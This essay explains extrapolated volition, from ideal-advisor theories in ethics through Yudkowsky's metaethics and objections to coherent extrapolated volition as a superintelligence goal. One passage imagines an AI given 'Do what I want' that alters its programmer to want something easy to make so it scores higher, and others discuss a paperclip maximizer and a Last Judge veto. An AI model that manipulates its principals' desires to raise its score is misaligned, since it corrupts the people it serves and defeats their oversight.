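# Extrapolated volition: what we would want if we knew more, as a theory of "should" and as a goal for AI

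## What a better-informed self would want, and the roots of the idea in ideal-advisor theories

Extrapolated volition is the idea that people should want what they would want if they knew more, had more time to weigh arguments and understood themselves better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed it while asking what goal people ought to give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. In metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true, the idea serves as a theory of what "should" refers to. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right aims, it is the basis for a proposed goal called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which draws on the extrapolated wishes of all living humans. Both uses start from what a single person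 would want if better informed, and philosophers had been developing similar ideas since the nineteenth century.

### Decision and volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) introduces the idea with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this could tell Fred, open both boxes for him, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. The helper could even let Fred make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. But it would be odd for the helper to hand Fred box A and consider the job done because he got what he asked for.

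Fred's *decision* is to take box A. His *volition*, in Yudkowsky's terms, is the sense in which he still wants box B. If he gets box A, he will be disappointed and will predictably wish he had chosen differently, since he chose it only as a guess at which box held the diamond. The theory builds on the fact that Fred would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. Working out what he would have chosen is extrapolation. When the change to Fred is as small as learning one fact, people extrapolate without noticing and just say that he wants box B.

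In a harder case from the same paper, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what code a safe AI should have. To answer it, he would need years of education, new skills, and views on moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible Freds who went through all that would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognize any of them. Yet some of the wishes he already has are relevant. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips.

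### Three directions of extrapolation

Saying what someone would want if they were improved means little until the improvements are specified. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, lists three improvements.

One way to extrapolate what a person wants is to imagine that they knew more, both about the facts and about what actions would lead to. Suppose a friend asks you for orange juice, and you find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would have asked for it if they had known there was no orange juice.

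Another is the chance to consider more arguments and judge whether they are valid. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. But the arguments must not work by "hacking" the listener's brain. A pattern of flashing lights that made the same person indifferent to the Capulets would not count, because it would change the desire without offering an argument.

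The last is reflectivity, which covers self-knowledge and, to some degree, self-control. Suppose you campaign to outlaw green shoes and believe your motives are good. If you saw a printout of your own emotions, it would show much bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and you would change your mind. Self-control is more delicate because it raises the question of which parts of a person should govern the others.

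A grimmer example shows how Yudkowsky would answer. Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. In fact, Fred hates Steve, and the rest is rationalization. But Fred also thinks hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody, a hope that would grow stronger as he matured. If he hated less, he would be horrified at his earlier plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The decision rests on Fred's own view of which part of himself he would rather be, not on an outside moral standard.

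The lemonade case is the least ambitious of these, since extrapolation corrects only the friend's choice of means and leaves the aim, a cold drink, unchanged. In the Steve case, extrapolation changes the aims themselves.

### Spread, muddle and distance

The 2004 paper gives three rough measures of how trustworthy an extrapolation is. Yudkowsky called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

*Spread* is how widely an extrapolation scatters over possible outcomes. Your volition about bananas has spread if the best possible forecast is a 30% chance that you will want one tomorrow, rather than a definite yes or no. The uncertainty might come from quantum randomness, missing information, or a calculation too large for anyone to finish. Improving a person can increase or reduce spread. Someone unsure what kind of person to become carries that doubt into many other decisions. But someone torn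 between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, as a nicer person, predictably move to Australia.

*Muddle* is the degree to which a person's extrapolated wishes contradict each other. For example, you might not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but complain indignantly that you wanted one if you didn't. Someone who could predict both reactions perfectly would still not know whether to give you the banana.

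*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as that person is now. It also reflects how firm the steps were that led to the wish. The paper's grades of distance, matched here with its own examples, are these:

| Grade | How the present self would take it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | It is the actual decision | Fred asks for box A |
| Short | Would readily agree once someone explained | Fred wants box B |
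| Medium | Would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious | Fred does not want Steve dead |
| Long | Would find it blankly incomprehensible | A remote future self prizes cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow |

Yudkowsky thinks friends should extrapolate each other's volition only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and far too ready to run someone else's life for that person's own good. Society accepts an exception for parents and children. Yudkowsky does not apply the rule unchanged to a genie or a machine that can grant any wish, because obeying a disastrous wish to the letter would not help Fred.

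### Informed desire from Sidgwick to Brandt

Yudkowsky has written that he developed his position for AI and looked for the closest views in philosophy afterward. So although his position closely resembles ideal-advisor theories, it mostly wasn't borrowed from them. Philosophers were asking what makes something good for a person. The simplest answer, which goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, is that the person desires it.

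In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick thought that a person's good could not simply be whatever they desire. People desire champagne that is sure to disagree with them, and revenge when their real interest lies in making peace. They also sometimes get what they wanted and find it worthless. Sidgwick proposed considering what a person would desire given a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual," of what attaining it would be like.

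Sidgwick then saw a problem with judging a life by whether the person later regrets it. Some conduct changes what people want, so that they come to prefer their lesser good, and a man who lives as a "contented pig" may never regret it. So Sidgwick defined a man's good on the whole as what he would *now* desire and seek if he accurately foresaw, and could adequately imagine, all the consequences of every course open to him. This definition rests on facts, actual and hypothetical, and assumes no judgment of value. Sidgwick found it intelligible, but thought it somewhat paradoxical to suppose that people ordinarily mean anything so elaborate. He thought it closer to common sense to add that reason directs a person to pursue this good.

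In 1971, John Rawls applied a similar test to whole plans of life. A rational plan must satisfy some fairly uncontroversial principles. For instance, it must use effective means, and no alternative plan may achieve everything it does and something more. Of the many plans that pass, the one a person would choose with full awareness of the relevant facts, and after careful thought about the consequences, determines that person's good. Later in the decade, Richard Brandt returned to single desires. He considered a desire rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person reflects vividly on the available facts without bringing in any value judgments.

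### Why Railton's ideal self gives advice

These theories share a weakness, and fixing it produced the version closest to extrapolated volition. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) traces how the weakness arises. In the simplest version, something is good for me if and only if I desire it. That fails when I want a strong drug and don't know its long-term effects, so the next version uses what I would desire with full information. But information doesn't help someone who can't understand it, doesn't know what the relevant experiences are like, or reasons badly from ends to means. The theory therefore adds intellectual capacity, then experience of all the lives open to me, then instrumental rationality. The person whose desires count is now hardly like me. If I am a laborer with little schooling and my informed self has known the joy of proving complicated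 theorems, his desire to work on a hard mathematical problem has little to do with what makes my life go well.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, changed the question put to the informed self. He imagines an actual person, A, and a counterpart, A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own psychology, body, circumstances and history. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ found himself in A's actual condition. Something is good for A just when it satisfies an interest that this procedure would pick out.

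Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, which people often can't detect by introspection, and that milk would make him worse. He also sees that plenty of clear fluids would help, even with the homesickness, though Lonnie will find them distasteful. Lonnie-Plus is not thirsty himself, but his desire is that if he were in Lonnie's place, he would want clear fluids.

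Railton asks what A+ would want for A, not what A+ wants for himself, because idealizing A changes his interests. A+ presumably wants no more information, since he already has all there is. If his own wants defined A's good, learning something new would not be good for A, however ignorant A was. But if A+ is asked what he would want in A's position, he can recommend a good deal of learning. Philosophers use the term "conditional fallacy" for defining a thing by what would hold under some condition when meeting that condition would change the thing. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, presents treating A+ as an advisor to A as Railton's way around this fallacy. Theories that define a person's good as what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want for the actual person are now called ideal-advisor theories.

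Railton does not think the adviser's wanting something makes it good. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks on offer, and Lonnie-Plus wants them for Lonnie because he knows those facts. Railton compares the adviser to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and puts the chance of a certain rate of decay at one fifth. The estimate is right because of the physical facts, which would be the same if no one had made it.

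Railton's formula covers only what is good *for* someone, not what is morally right. He allows that some people may, by their nature, need things that others find repulsive if they are to flourish. Extrapolated volition applies a similar method more broadly, to explain "should" in general. Philosophers still discuss the narrower formula in its own right nearly forty years later, as Zhuang (2025) does in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

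### Why the view attracts

Much of the appeal of such theories comes from two intuitions. The first is that a person's good must connect with what can move that person. If Lonnie would stay indifferent to something no matter how much he learned about it, it is hard to see how it could be part of *his* good. The second is that motives formed with good information are better than motives formed without it. If we count every actual desire, we satisfy the first intuition but have no grounds for criticizing Lonnie's craving for milk. A list of goods drawn up by someone else could give us those grounds, but Lonnie might not care about anything on it. An ideal adviser who starts out as Lonnie and then learns more seems to satisfy both intuitions.

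Railton observes that people who want something but wonder whether it is good for them usually suspect that they know too little or have not thought clearly. Their doubt would ease if they learned that, with full information, they would still want themselves to want it. Learning the opposite might not end the desire, but most people would count it as a reason not to act on it. Railton concedes that logic may not require this reaction, which may be "merely psychological." He accepts this because a naturalistic theory of value starts from such psychological facts.

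### Two other antecedents

Arbital groups the ideal-advisor theories of Railton and the economist John Harsanyi with two other antecedents. One is reflective equilibrium, a method of moral reasoning that Rawls made famous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person using it adjusts general principles to fit considered judgments about cases, and judgments to fit principles, until the two agree. In the narrow version the original judgments change very little, while in the wide version the person also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, and may revise any judgment as a result. The wide version is the closest philosophical match for extrapolating what someone would want after considering more arguments. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, Nelson Goodman had already used the method in 1955 to justify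 rules of logic, though not under that name.

The other is Frank Jackson's moral functionalism, a theory about the meaning of moral words. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) hold that "right" means whatever property fills the "right" role in folk morality. Folk morality is people's shared beliefs about which acts are right, how moral claims bear on one another, and how moral belief affects what people do. Because it contains inconsistencies and attitudes that people would do well to drop, *mature* folk morality, the version people would converge on after facing up to these faults, fixes the meaning. On this view, too, people can use a moral word competently before anyone knows exactly what it picks out.

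### A question a machine could compute

Yudkowsky adds to this tradition the requirement that a machine could in principle carry out the improvement. Railton can define Lonnie's good in terms of Lonnie-Plus without explaining how anyone would build or consult him, but a programmer needs that explanation. According to Arbital, telling an AI to compute what is "right" gives it a word, when it needs "an actual computable question."

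Yudkowsky has used chess to make the point. A chess program cannot follow an instruction to make good moves, or wise ones that the player will not regret, but it can use a rule that identifies winning positions, because it can search through moves and replies for a path to one. No computer can search the whole game, but the rule still defines the perfect move that a practical program approximates.

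For a person, the counterpart of the rule is what Yudkowsky calls a *dynamic*. An AI takes a detailed model of Fred's mind, adds knowledge that Fred lacks, such as which box holds the diamond, does "something complicated," and arrives at Fred's volition. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the name guarantees nothing, since one could give the same name to a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves. He considers it hopeless for programmers to write the complicated part by hand, and instead has in mind a generally intelligent AI that people teach to extrapolate.

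The knowledge step is the easiest to picture. Suppose a man reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An accurate model of him predicts that he will drink it. If the AI can separate what he believes from what he ultimately wants, it can replace his belief about the glass with its own more accurate one and run the model again, which now predicts that he would choose water. To extrapolate what he would want after considering more arguments or gaining self-knowledge, the AI could, for example, run the model for longer or give it a true description of itself. Those operations can change the modeled man's ultimate wants as well as his beliefs, so the designer also has to specify which changes count as improvements.

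## Extrapolated volition as an account of what "should" means

A programmer who built a machine that extrapolates Fred perfectly could still wonder why the result matters, since it might only forecast what Fred would end up wanting. Arbital's answer is a theory about the word "right". When people ask what is right, then as far as the question means anything, they are asking for the output of a function that rates possible states of the world. Extrapolating the asker's present way of making decisions would reveal which function it is. Yudkowsky worked out much of the theory in a series of blog posts in 2008, and philosophers and members of LessWrong, the online forum he founded, spent years arguing over it.

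### Beliefs about rightness worth keeping

The argument starts from what people believe about rightness before they have a theory of it. A person can be mistaken about what is right. An uneven division of a pie can be unfair even if nobody at the table notices. People can also learn more about what is right and correct their views.

Changing what you think is right should not change what is right. Suppose a pill would make you think it right to secretly murder twelve-year-olds. It would be absurd to conclude that you should take the pill because the murders would then be fine.

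Other beliefs are about what is good. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, including life, consciousness, activity, health, pleasure and happiness. Any item on the list might be a mistake, but the list can't be so wrong that the true answer is to make as many paperclips as possible. Nor can the right method for finding the answer be whichever one leads to the most paperclips.

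It seems fair to rule out an answer in advance, because a person with no idea what "right" means could not tell a wrong answer from a change of subject. In *The Meaning of Right*, one of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky recalls a time when he thought he knew nothing about morality and suspected that even the value of happiness might be a delusion. He wishes he had asked himself how, in that case, he knew that "Do whatever Emperor Ming says" was not the whole of morality. He had rejected rules like that one, so he must have known something about morality.

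### Tags on events

One way to keep these beliefs is to suppose that rightness is an extra property of events, beyond their physical makeup, which brains detect imperfectly. Arbital compares it to an XML tag, a label that programmers attach to a piece of data. If a kind act had such a tag, people could misread the tag, but it would still be there when nobody was looking, and a pill could not remove it.

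But there are no such tags, and if there were, brains would have no way to perceive them. It is also hard to see how natural selection could have made humans care about them. Even without these problems, swapping the tags on a murder and a rescue, while changing nothing else about either event, would not make the murder good. And if a tag can change while everything else about an event stays the same, it is unclear why anyone should care about the tag.

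The swapping argument works best against a crude version of the view. Philosophers who believe in irreducible moral properties usually hold that two events alike in every other way must have the same value, so they would deny that anyone could make the swap. They still need to explain how a brain could detect the property.

### Counting apples

Arbital's alternative begins with six apples on a table. None of the apples has a 6 attached to it, but there really are six. The number comes from applying a logical function, "count the apples on the table", to a physical situation. For the same table, the function's output is the same no matter who runs it, or whether anyone does.

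Sixness has the features people expect of rightness. You can miscount and then correct yourself by counting again. There are still six apples when nobody is in the room, and a pill that makes you believe there are seven does not add an apple. Nobody can change the number without changing the table or the apples, as they could with tags. Someone who often miscounts and has never seen the axioms of arithmetic can still be sure that the number of apples is not the paperclip in a friend's hand.

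The analogy also allows for the role of evolution. Humans count because of their evolutionary history, and with a different history their brains might have computed something else when they looked at the table, but there would still have been six apples on it.

Yudkowsky uses apples again in a later essay, *By Which It May Be Judged*, which discusses a scene by the novelist Terry Pratchett. In the scene, Death tells a character named Susan to grind the universe to powder and find "one atom of justice". Yudkowsky thinks Susan should have replied that people judge the universe by comparing it with something logical that is not in the universe, just as they use something logical to compare heaps of two and three apples.

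The function for rightness would be far bigger than the one for apples. It starts with Frankena's list and everything else a person now values. It also includes the arguments that might change the person's mind and the criteria they would accept for telling a valid argument from something that merely changes minds. Yudkowsky imagines a simple machine that plans how to save children, in which the label "should" stands for "leads to the child living". In a human, he thinks, the word stands for an enormous computation. People use their own version every day, though nobody can write it down. It covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else.

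Arbital calls this kind of move "rescuing the utility function", where a utility function is a rule that assigns each outcome a value. Suppose you care about heat and then learn that physics has no basic substance called heat. Things can still be warm, and you can go on caring about heat, which was always the disordered motion of particles. Someone who learns that there are no tags can likewise go on valuing life and happiness, and the theory should leave everyday moral argument unchanged.

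The apple example shows that a property can be real without being a tag, which answers the objection that a physical universe has no room for moral truth. But people who learn to count all learn the same function and can check one another's results. The example gives no reason to think that a person's moral thinking settles on one function in this way.

### The murder pill, worked through

According to Arbital, for each person at a given moment, "right" refers to one fixed output, the result of extrapolating that person's mind as it actually is at that moment. The person can only estimate this output, which stays the same even when they imagine having a different mind.

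The pill example shows what this adds to a plain ideal-advisor theory. Let E(m) be the ratings that result from extrapolating a mind m. Let m₀ be your mind now and m₁ the mind you would have after the pill. Suppose the pill changes what you ultimately want in a way that no amount of knowledge or reflection would undo. Then the murders are terrible according to E(m₀) and excellent according to E(m₁).

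Suppose we extend the plain theory from a person's own good to "should", so that you should do whatever your fully informed self would want you to do. Before you take the pill, that self has the values in E(m₀) and would want you to leave the pill alone, which is sound advice. But if you took it anyway, your informed self would from then on have the values in E(m₁), and the theory would imply that you should commit the murders.

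On the extrapolated-volition theory, when you say "right" today you refer to E(m₀), even when you are talking about tomorrow or about imaginary versions of yourself. The murders would therefore still be wrong after the pill, and the altered you would want something other than what is right. Philosophers call an expression that refers to the same thing in every hypothetical situation a *rigid designator*.

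The difference comes from fixing the standard of judgment, which an ideal-advisor theorist could also do by naming today's informed self as the permanent judge. Railton had no need to, because what is good for Lonnie, the dehydrated traveler, ought to change if Lonnie's body or tastes change. The wrongness of murder ought not to change in this way.

In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's summary of his view, "'I should X' means that I would attempt to X were I fully informed." He asks what would happen if a programmer gave an AI the goal "Do what I want." Suppose the AI scores each outcome by multiplying how strongly the programmer wants something by how much of it exists. Twenty units of something he weakly wants score 20, and thirty units of something he strongly wants score 60. If the thing he weakly wants is hard to make, the AI scores higher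 by altering him to strongly want something easy to make, such as iron atoms, and then making plenty of them. Forbidding the AI to alter him won't work, because even talking to people changes them.

Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, one calculates 2 + 3, while the other calculates what it will itself display, so any number it displays is correct. He thinks people are like the first calculator. Someone wondering what to do asks what will keep their friends from getting hurt, not "What will I decide?"

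### Where the theory sits in metaethics

Arbital classifies the theory as *cognitivist*, because moral statements can be true or false and a person can believe a false one. It is *naturalist*, because it uses no moral properties beyond what the natural world and logic supply. It is also *reductionist*, because rightness consists of something else, which a machine could in principle compute. You mostly could not discover the reduction by thinking about the word "right", since you would need a complete description of your own mind and more computing power than anyone has.

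Arbital's last label for the theory is *externalist*, meaning that it rejects the common belief that a valid moral argument should be able to persuade every possible mind that isn't making some clear mistake. Philosophers more often use "internalism" for a narrower claim, that sincerely judging an act to be right must give a person some motive to do it.

The counterexample is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. It can be brilliant at physics and planning, understand exactly what humans mean by "unjust", and predict which acts they would call unjust. It still makes paperclips, and it does so without any error about the facts or about how to reach its goal. According to Arbital, it doesn't disagree with anyone about what is right, because it isn't trying to do what is right.

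Someone who still wants to require that a valid moral argument persuade every mind can respond in two ways. They can conclude that there are no valid moral arguments, since none will move the machine. But that conclusion won't move the machine either, so it is hard to see what accepting the conclusion would achieve. Or they can insist that any reasonable mind must see that paperclips are pointless. Arbital dismisses this as a word game, because nobody could find the place in the machine's code where a persuasive argument gets lost. It also considers the word game dangerous if it leads developers to expect good behavior from any sufficiently intelligent AI.

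The argument is convincing as a prediction about what intelligent machines would do. It is less convincing against a philosopher who uses "unreasonable" as a criticism. That philosopher can agree that the machine will never change its mind and that its code has no bug, and still hold that the machine has reason to stop.

### Is extrapolated volition good?

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that no one can define "good" in other terms. Given any proposed definition, such as "good means pleasant", a competent speaker can still ask whether what is pleasant is good, and the question seems real. If the two words meant the same, it would be as trivial as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. The same argument applies to extrapolated volition, since people can wonder whether what they would want after extrapolation is good.

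Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that "right" and "that big function" refer to the same computation. If you could replace each term with everything it stands for, asking whether they are the same would be asking whether "A=A". Arbital adds that the identity need not be obvious, and that a person might have to think for a long time and hear many arguments before seeing it.

This reply succeeds against Moore's argument as he gave it. People could sensibly ask whether heat was the motion of particles, even though it was. A question can seem open to someone who knows two names for one thing but hasn't realized that they refer to the same thing. But the reply shows only that the theory might be true, and a harder version of the question remains. If someone who knew every detail of their own extrapolation and accepted every step could still sensibly ask whether its result was right, ignorance would not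 explain why.

Yudkowsky would answer that you would be using the function you are asking about to ask the question. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, objects to a later form of this answer in *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013). Yudkowsky had imagined a rival function under which the best act is to turn everything into paperclips, and argued that anyone who tries to spell out what "better" means will arrive at life and consciousness instead. He concluded that moral judgment is logic "all the way down". Pigliucci thinks this relies on an unstated assumption that life is better than paperclips. He argues that logic needs axioms, and that the axioms for morality come from the biology of social animals.

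The two are closer than this suggests. Yudkowsky agrees that evolution explains why humans compute this function and not the paperclip one. He denies that evolution *justifies* the function, since no moral principle tells people to do what evolution shaped them to do. He admits that his account is still circular, because people judge their values with the values they have. He thinks nobody can avoid this, and that the alternative is to reason with no values at all, like a rock.

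### Bob and Sally

In 2008 the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that Yudkowsky's account can't explain moral disagreement. Bob says that abortion is wrong, and Sally says that it isn't. If "right" names one function when Bob uses it and another when Sally does, they may not be disagreeing, just as two people on the phone don't disagree when one says "It's raining here" and the other says "No, it isn't raining here." Chappell argued that, on Yudkowsky's account, Bob's claim is true if Bob's own norms prohibit abortion, and Sally has no reason to dispute that they do. Since people plainly do have moral disagreements, he concluded, Yudkowsky must be describing something other than morality.

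Yudkowsky quotes the objection at the start of *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* and replies that Sally may well dispute Bob's claim, because Bob has no direct access to the output of his own function. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus can sense, or he may have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness. He may have decided to disregard his Christian upbringing without noticing that it still determines his conclusion. Sally can point out any of these errors.

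To really disagree, they must also be talking about the same thing. Yudkowsky thinks both assume they are, since each expects that most humans would come to share their view after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments. If their functions gave different answers about abortion, that assumption would be false, and both would be wrong to think they disagreed. He advises against saying this of another human being. If a fully informed psychopath would take a pill that cured him, even he shares enough with other people to argue with them.

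Chappell replied in the comments that he had been imagining the case Yudkowsky set aside, in which Bob's norms prohibit abortion and Sally's allow it. He thinks the two would still disagree, even if no argument could change either one's mind. On his view, the concept of morality involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents, and a person can fall short of them without being able to recognize it.

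Yudkowsky's reply works for ordinary disputes, as long as people's functions mostly match. It also explains how a person can be wrong by their own standards, which a cruder relativism cannot. But it does not answer Chappell's case. Yudkowsky accepts the consequence there, and how serious a problem this is depends on how often such cases occur. If extrapolated humans would differ widely, many moral arguments would turn out to be misunderstandings, and the theory would no longer leave ordinary morality unchanged.

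The same difficulty can arise within one life, because the theory fixes the meaning of "right" for a person at a particular moment. Someone who gives up an old prejudice after hearing a good argument was mistaken before, because what they meant by "right" already took that argument into account. But if the change came from an illness or a new set of friends, the earlier and later selves may just mean different things by "right".

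### If extrapolation gives no answer

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky describes his present values as an approximation to the morality he would have if he heard all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent." Wei Dai objected in a LessWrong comment that a typical person's morality, once extrapolated, may not be coherent at all. "Right" would then refer to nothing, and "it's right to save that child" would be meaningless. Dai thinks the word should mean something even in that case. He also worried that an AI built to do what is right would then do nothing.

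The clause suggests the reply that coherence can be partial. A person's function might give a firm answer about the child but none about some puzzle in population ethics. An act could count as right if the person would approve of it under every acceptable way of extrapolating them. "Right" would then name nothing only if different extrapolations gave different answers even in the easiest cases.

This makes the objection less alarming but doesn't remove it. Arbital describes the output of extrapolation as a single constant, and a theory on which many questions have no answer is weaker than that. Falling back on a person's present preferences wherever extrapolation fails doesn't help either. Dai thought that any acceptable meaning of "right" must guide him at least as well as his present preferences do. But if those preferences determined what is right, people could be wrong about it only by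 misreading their own wishes, and the theory was meant to allow for deeper mistakes. Dai's objection therefore limits the theory, which works for a given person only to the extent that their extrapolation is coherent.

Within days, Dai (2011) made another argument, in *Another Argument Against Eliezer's Meta-Ethics*, that does not depend on coherence. Dai asks whether the idealized Yudkowsky would use the word "right". It seems implausible that he would not. If he means something different by it than the real Yudkowsky does, then the real Yudkowsky is wrong about what the word means. If he means the same thing, then when he asks what is right, he is asking what he himself will conclude, and whatever he concludes will be true.

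One commenter replied that the idealized self is only a function that takes in a statement and returns a rating. The function can refer to its own ratings, as many computer programs call themselves, as long as every chain of references ends. Dai called this perhaps the most promising solution, but he asked how the function would evaluate an argument over whether to maximize average or total happiness, and what "right" would mean during that evaluation.

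Yudkowsky's two calculators suggest an answer. An idealized self that asked "What will I conclude?" would be like the calculator that is correct whatever it displays. It should instead ask about the considerations that make up the function, such as survival, fairness and fun, and use "right" only as a name for the whole. This removes the circularity. But if those considerations support average and total happiness equally, the theory implies that neither answer is right.

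## Coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a superintelligent AI

If Bob and Sally might mean different things by "right", anyone giving a superintelligence a goal has to decide whose extrapolated volition it should follow. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that it follow everyone's. The AI would work out what all living humans would want if they were better informed, more thoughtful and more like the people they wish they were, and it would act only on the wishes they shared.

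This plan doesn't depend on the theory of "should". People can agree about what an AI ought to do without meaning exactly the same thing by "right". Yudkowsky also denies that the result would have any moral authority, and he would feel no obligation to change his mind if he disagreed with it.

### From single minds to humanity

As in Yudkowsky's example of Fred, the AI would model each person's mind and estimate the effect of upgrades, such as a year of thinking or another fifty years of growing up. It only has to predict the results, so nobody would perform the upgrades on real people. It may predict a population better than an individual. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with some proposition. A very detailed model of a person might itself be conscious, but Yudkowsky worried that ruling out such models could bias the predictions.

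CEV also extrapolates people as if they "had grown up farther together". Someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently from someone with friends and critics, so the AI has to predict how people would influence one another. People have some say in how the AI extrapolates them. If Fred hates Steve, for example, the AI checks whether Fred would want that hatred to count before it works out what his volition favors.

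The AI then looks for agreement and acts where it finds enough. It leaves options open where the future depends on choices that humanity hasn't made and the AI can't predict. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of people who nearly all want to avoid being eaten by a paperclip maximizer but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should stop the paperclip maximizer but not intervene over the toppings. If its predictions are too chaotic to support an answer, it should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

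### Why "no" is easier than "yes"

In Yudkowsky's proposal, agreement on a wish grows as more people actively share it, and as they hold it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. Active opposition reduces agreement, but it does so less when it is muddled, coming from people whose wishes contradict each other. A minor, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference among 10%.

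He gives no formula, but a made-up one shows how this could happen. Suppose the AI multiplies the percentage of people who hold a wish by its strength and its clarity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the 60% score 0.3 for strength and 0.5 for clarity, their wish counts for 9. If the 10% score 1 on both, their wish counts for 10. According to Arbital, this kind of weighting would let a small group of vegans protect animals, since few other people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for everyone.

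Stopping something also takes less agreement than bringing it about, because steering humanity into a narrow set of futures closes off far more possibilities than ruling that set out. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky doesn't think this justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies preventing anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

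The rule needs a way to measure how narrow a set of futures is, because the same action can be described either as preventing something or as bringing something about. Ending all disease, for example, prevents illness but also brings about one very specific condition, a world without disease.

### The initial dynamic and the Last Judge

CEV is meant to be an *initial dynamic*, the first procedure that the AI runs. Its main purpose is to find out what humanity would want next, which might be a better method of extrapolation, a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. The programmers don't have to get everything right, but their first version has to work well enough to answer this question.

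Yudkowsky starts with a collective procedure rather than giving each person a separate wish. A collective procedure could later switch to individual wishes, but people given individual wishes would have no way to change the rules for how those wishes interact, so any mistake in the rules would be permanent. The programmers would also have to decide in advance who counts as an individual. A six-month-old's extrapolated wishes might not include growing into a human adult.

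Having someone check the result before the AI acts on it could catch a programming error that might otherwise go unnoticed until it destroyed everyone. But the checker might veto a good future, because someone today would probably find something in it horrifying. If Americans from 1800 could have seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage.

Yudkowsky considers appointing a *Last Judge*, a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. To keep any other information from getting out, Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. Programmers may switch off a CEV but may not steer it. If a design fails, they may try another, up to about three in all. Choosing among three designs would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

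### What Yudkowsky called obsolete

Two days after publishing the 2004 paper on CEV, Yudkowsky added the sentence "This essay is already obsolete!" He was referring to the paper's confusion between two purposes. It described both a first procedure for finding out what humanity wants and a "Nice Place to Live" in which CEV would go on running the world. He was not abandoning CEV, though people often say that he did so almost as soon as he had published it.

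A place to live might need a small set of background rules that people could learn and understand. In a first procedure, such rules would be guesses, and harder to remove later than to add. Yudkowsky decided that the rules about coherence and influence had the same problem. If every change required broad compromise, humanity might never replace the programmers' first attempt with something much better. He kept the weighting rules only as a possible part of the first procedure, if they didn't get in the way.

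Yudkowsky warned that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005. But the Arbital entry on CEV, to which he added a note in 2023, still presents it as the ideal use of a superintelligence for people who are sure they can align one with a very complicated goal.

### The case for asking everyone

Much of the argument is about fairness. The programmers are ordinary people who happen to be building the AI, so they would wrong everyone else if they extrapolated only themselves and their friends. Giving everyone a volcano lair because the programmers like them would be unfair to people who don't want one, even though it wouldn't be selfish. But people would hurt themselves with foolish wishes if the AI granted their literal requests. Arbital concludes that "just about the least jerky thing you can do" is to have the AI do what everyone would agree on if they knew what it knew.

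Yudkowsky tests this by imagining that al-Qaeda has competent AI programmers who are afraid of making a mistake. He asks what advice he would want them to follow. He can't tell them to adopt his values, because they would refuse, and they can't usefully tell him to implement the Qur'an. But each side could advise the other to extrapolate beyond its present beliefs and include everyone in the world. The argument works only for people who admit they might be wrong about what matters most to them.

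CEV also leaves room for moral growth. Ancient Greeks who programmed a superintelligence with their own values might have told it to maximize glorious deaths in battle, and people today may be making mistakes that are just as bad. Yudkowsky suggests that we might come to see keeping chimpanzees in cages, or even sending children to school, as a crime. CEV follows the changes in values that come from learning facts, considering arguments and understanding oneself. Letting the AI's values drift wouldn't work, since not every change is an improvement. Asking the AI to predict what civilization will believe in a thousand years wouldn't work either, because its own actions would affect the answer, and by then people might have accidentally put themselves in a state of bliss while modifying their brains.

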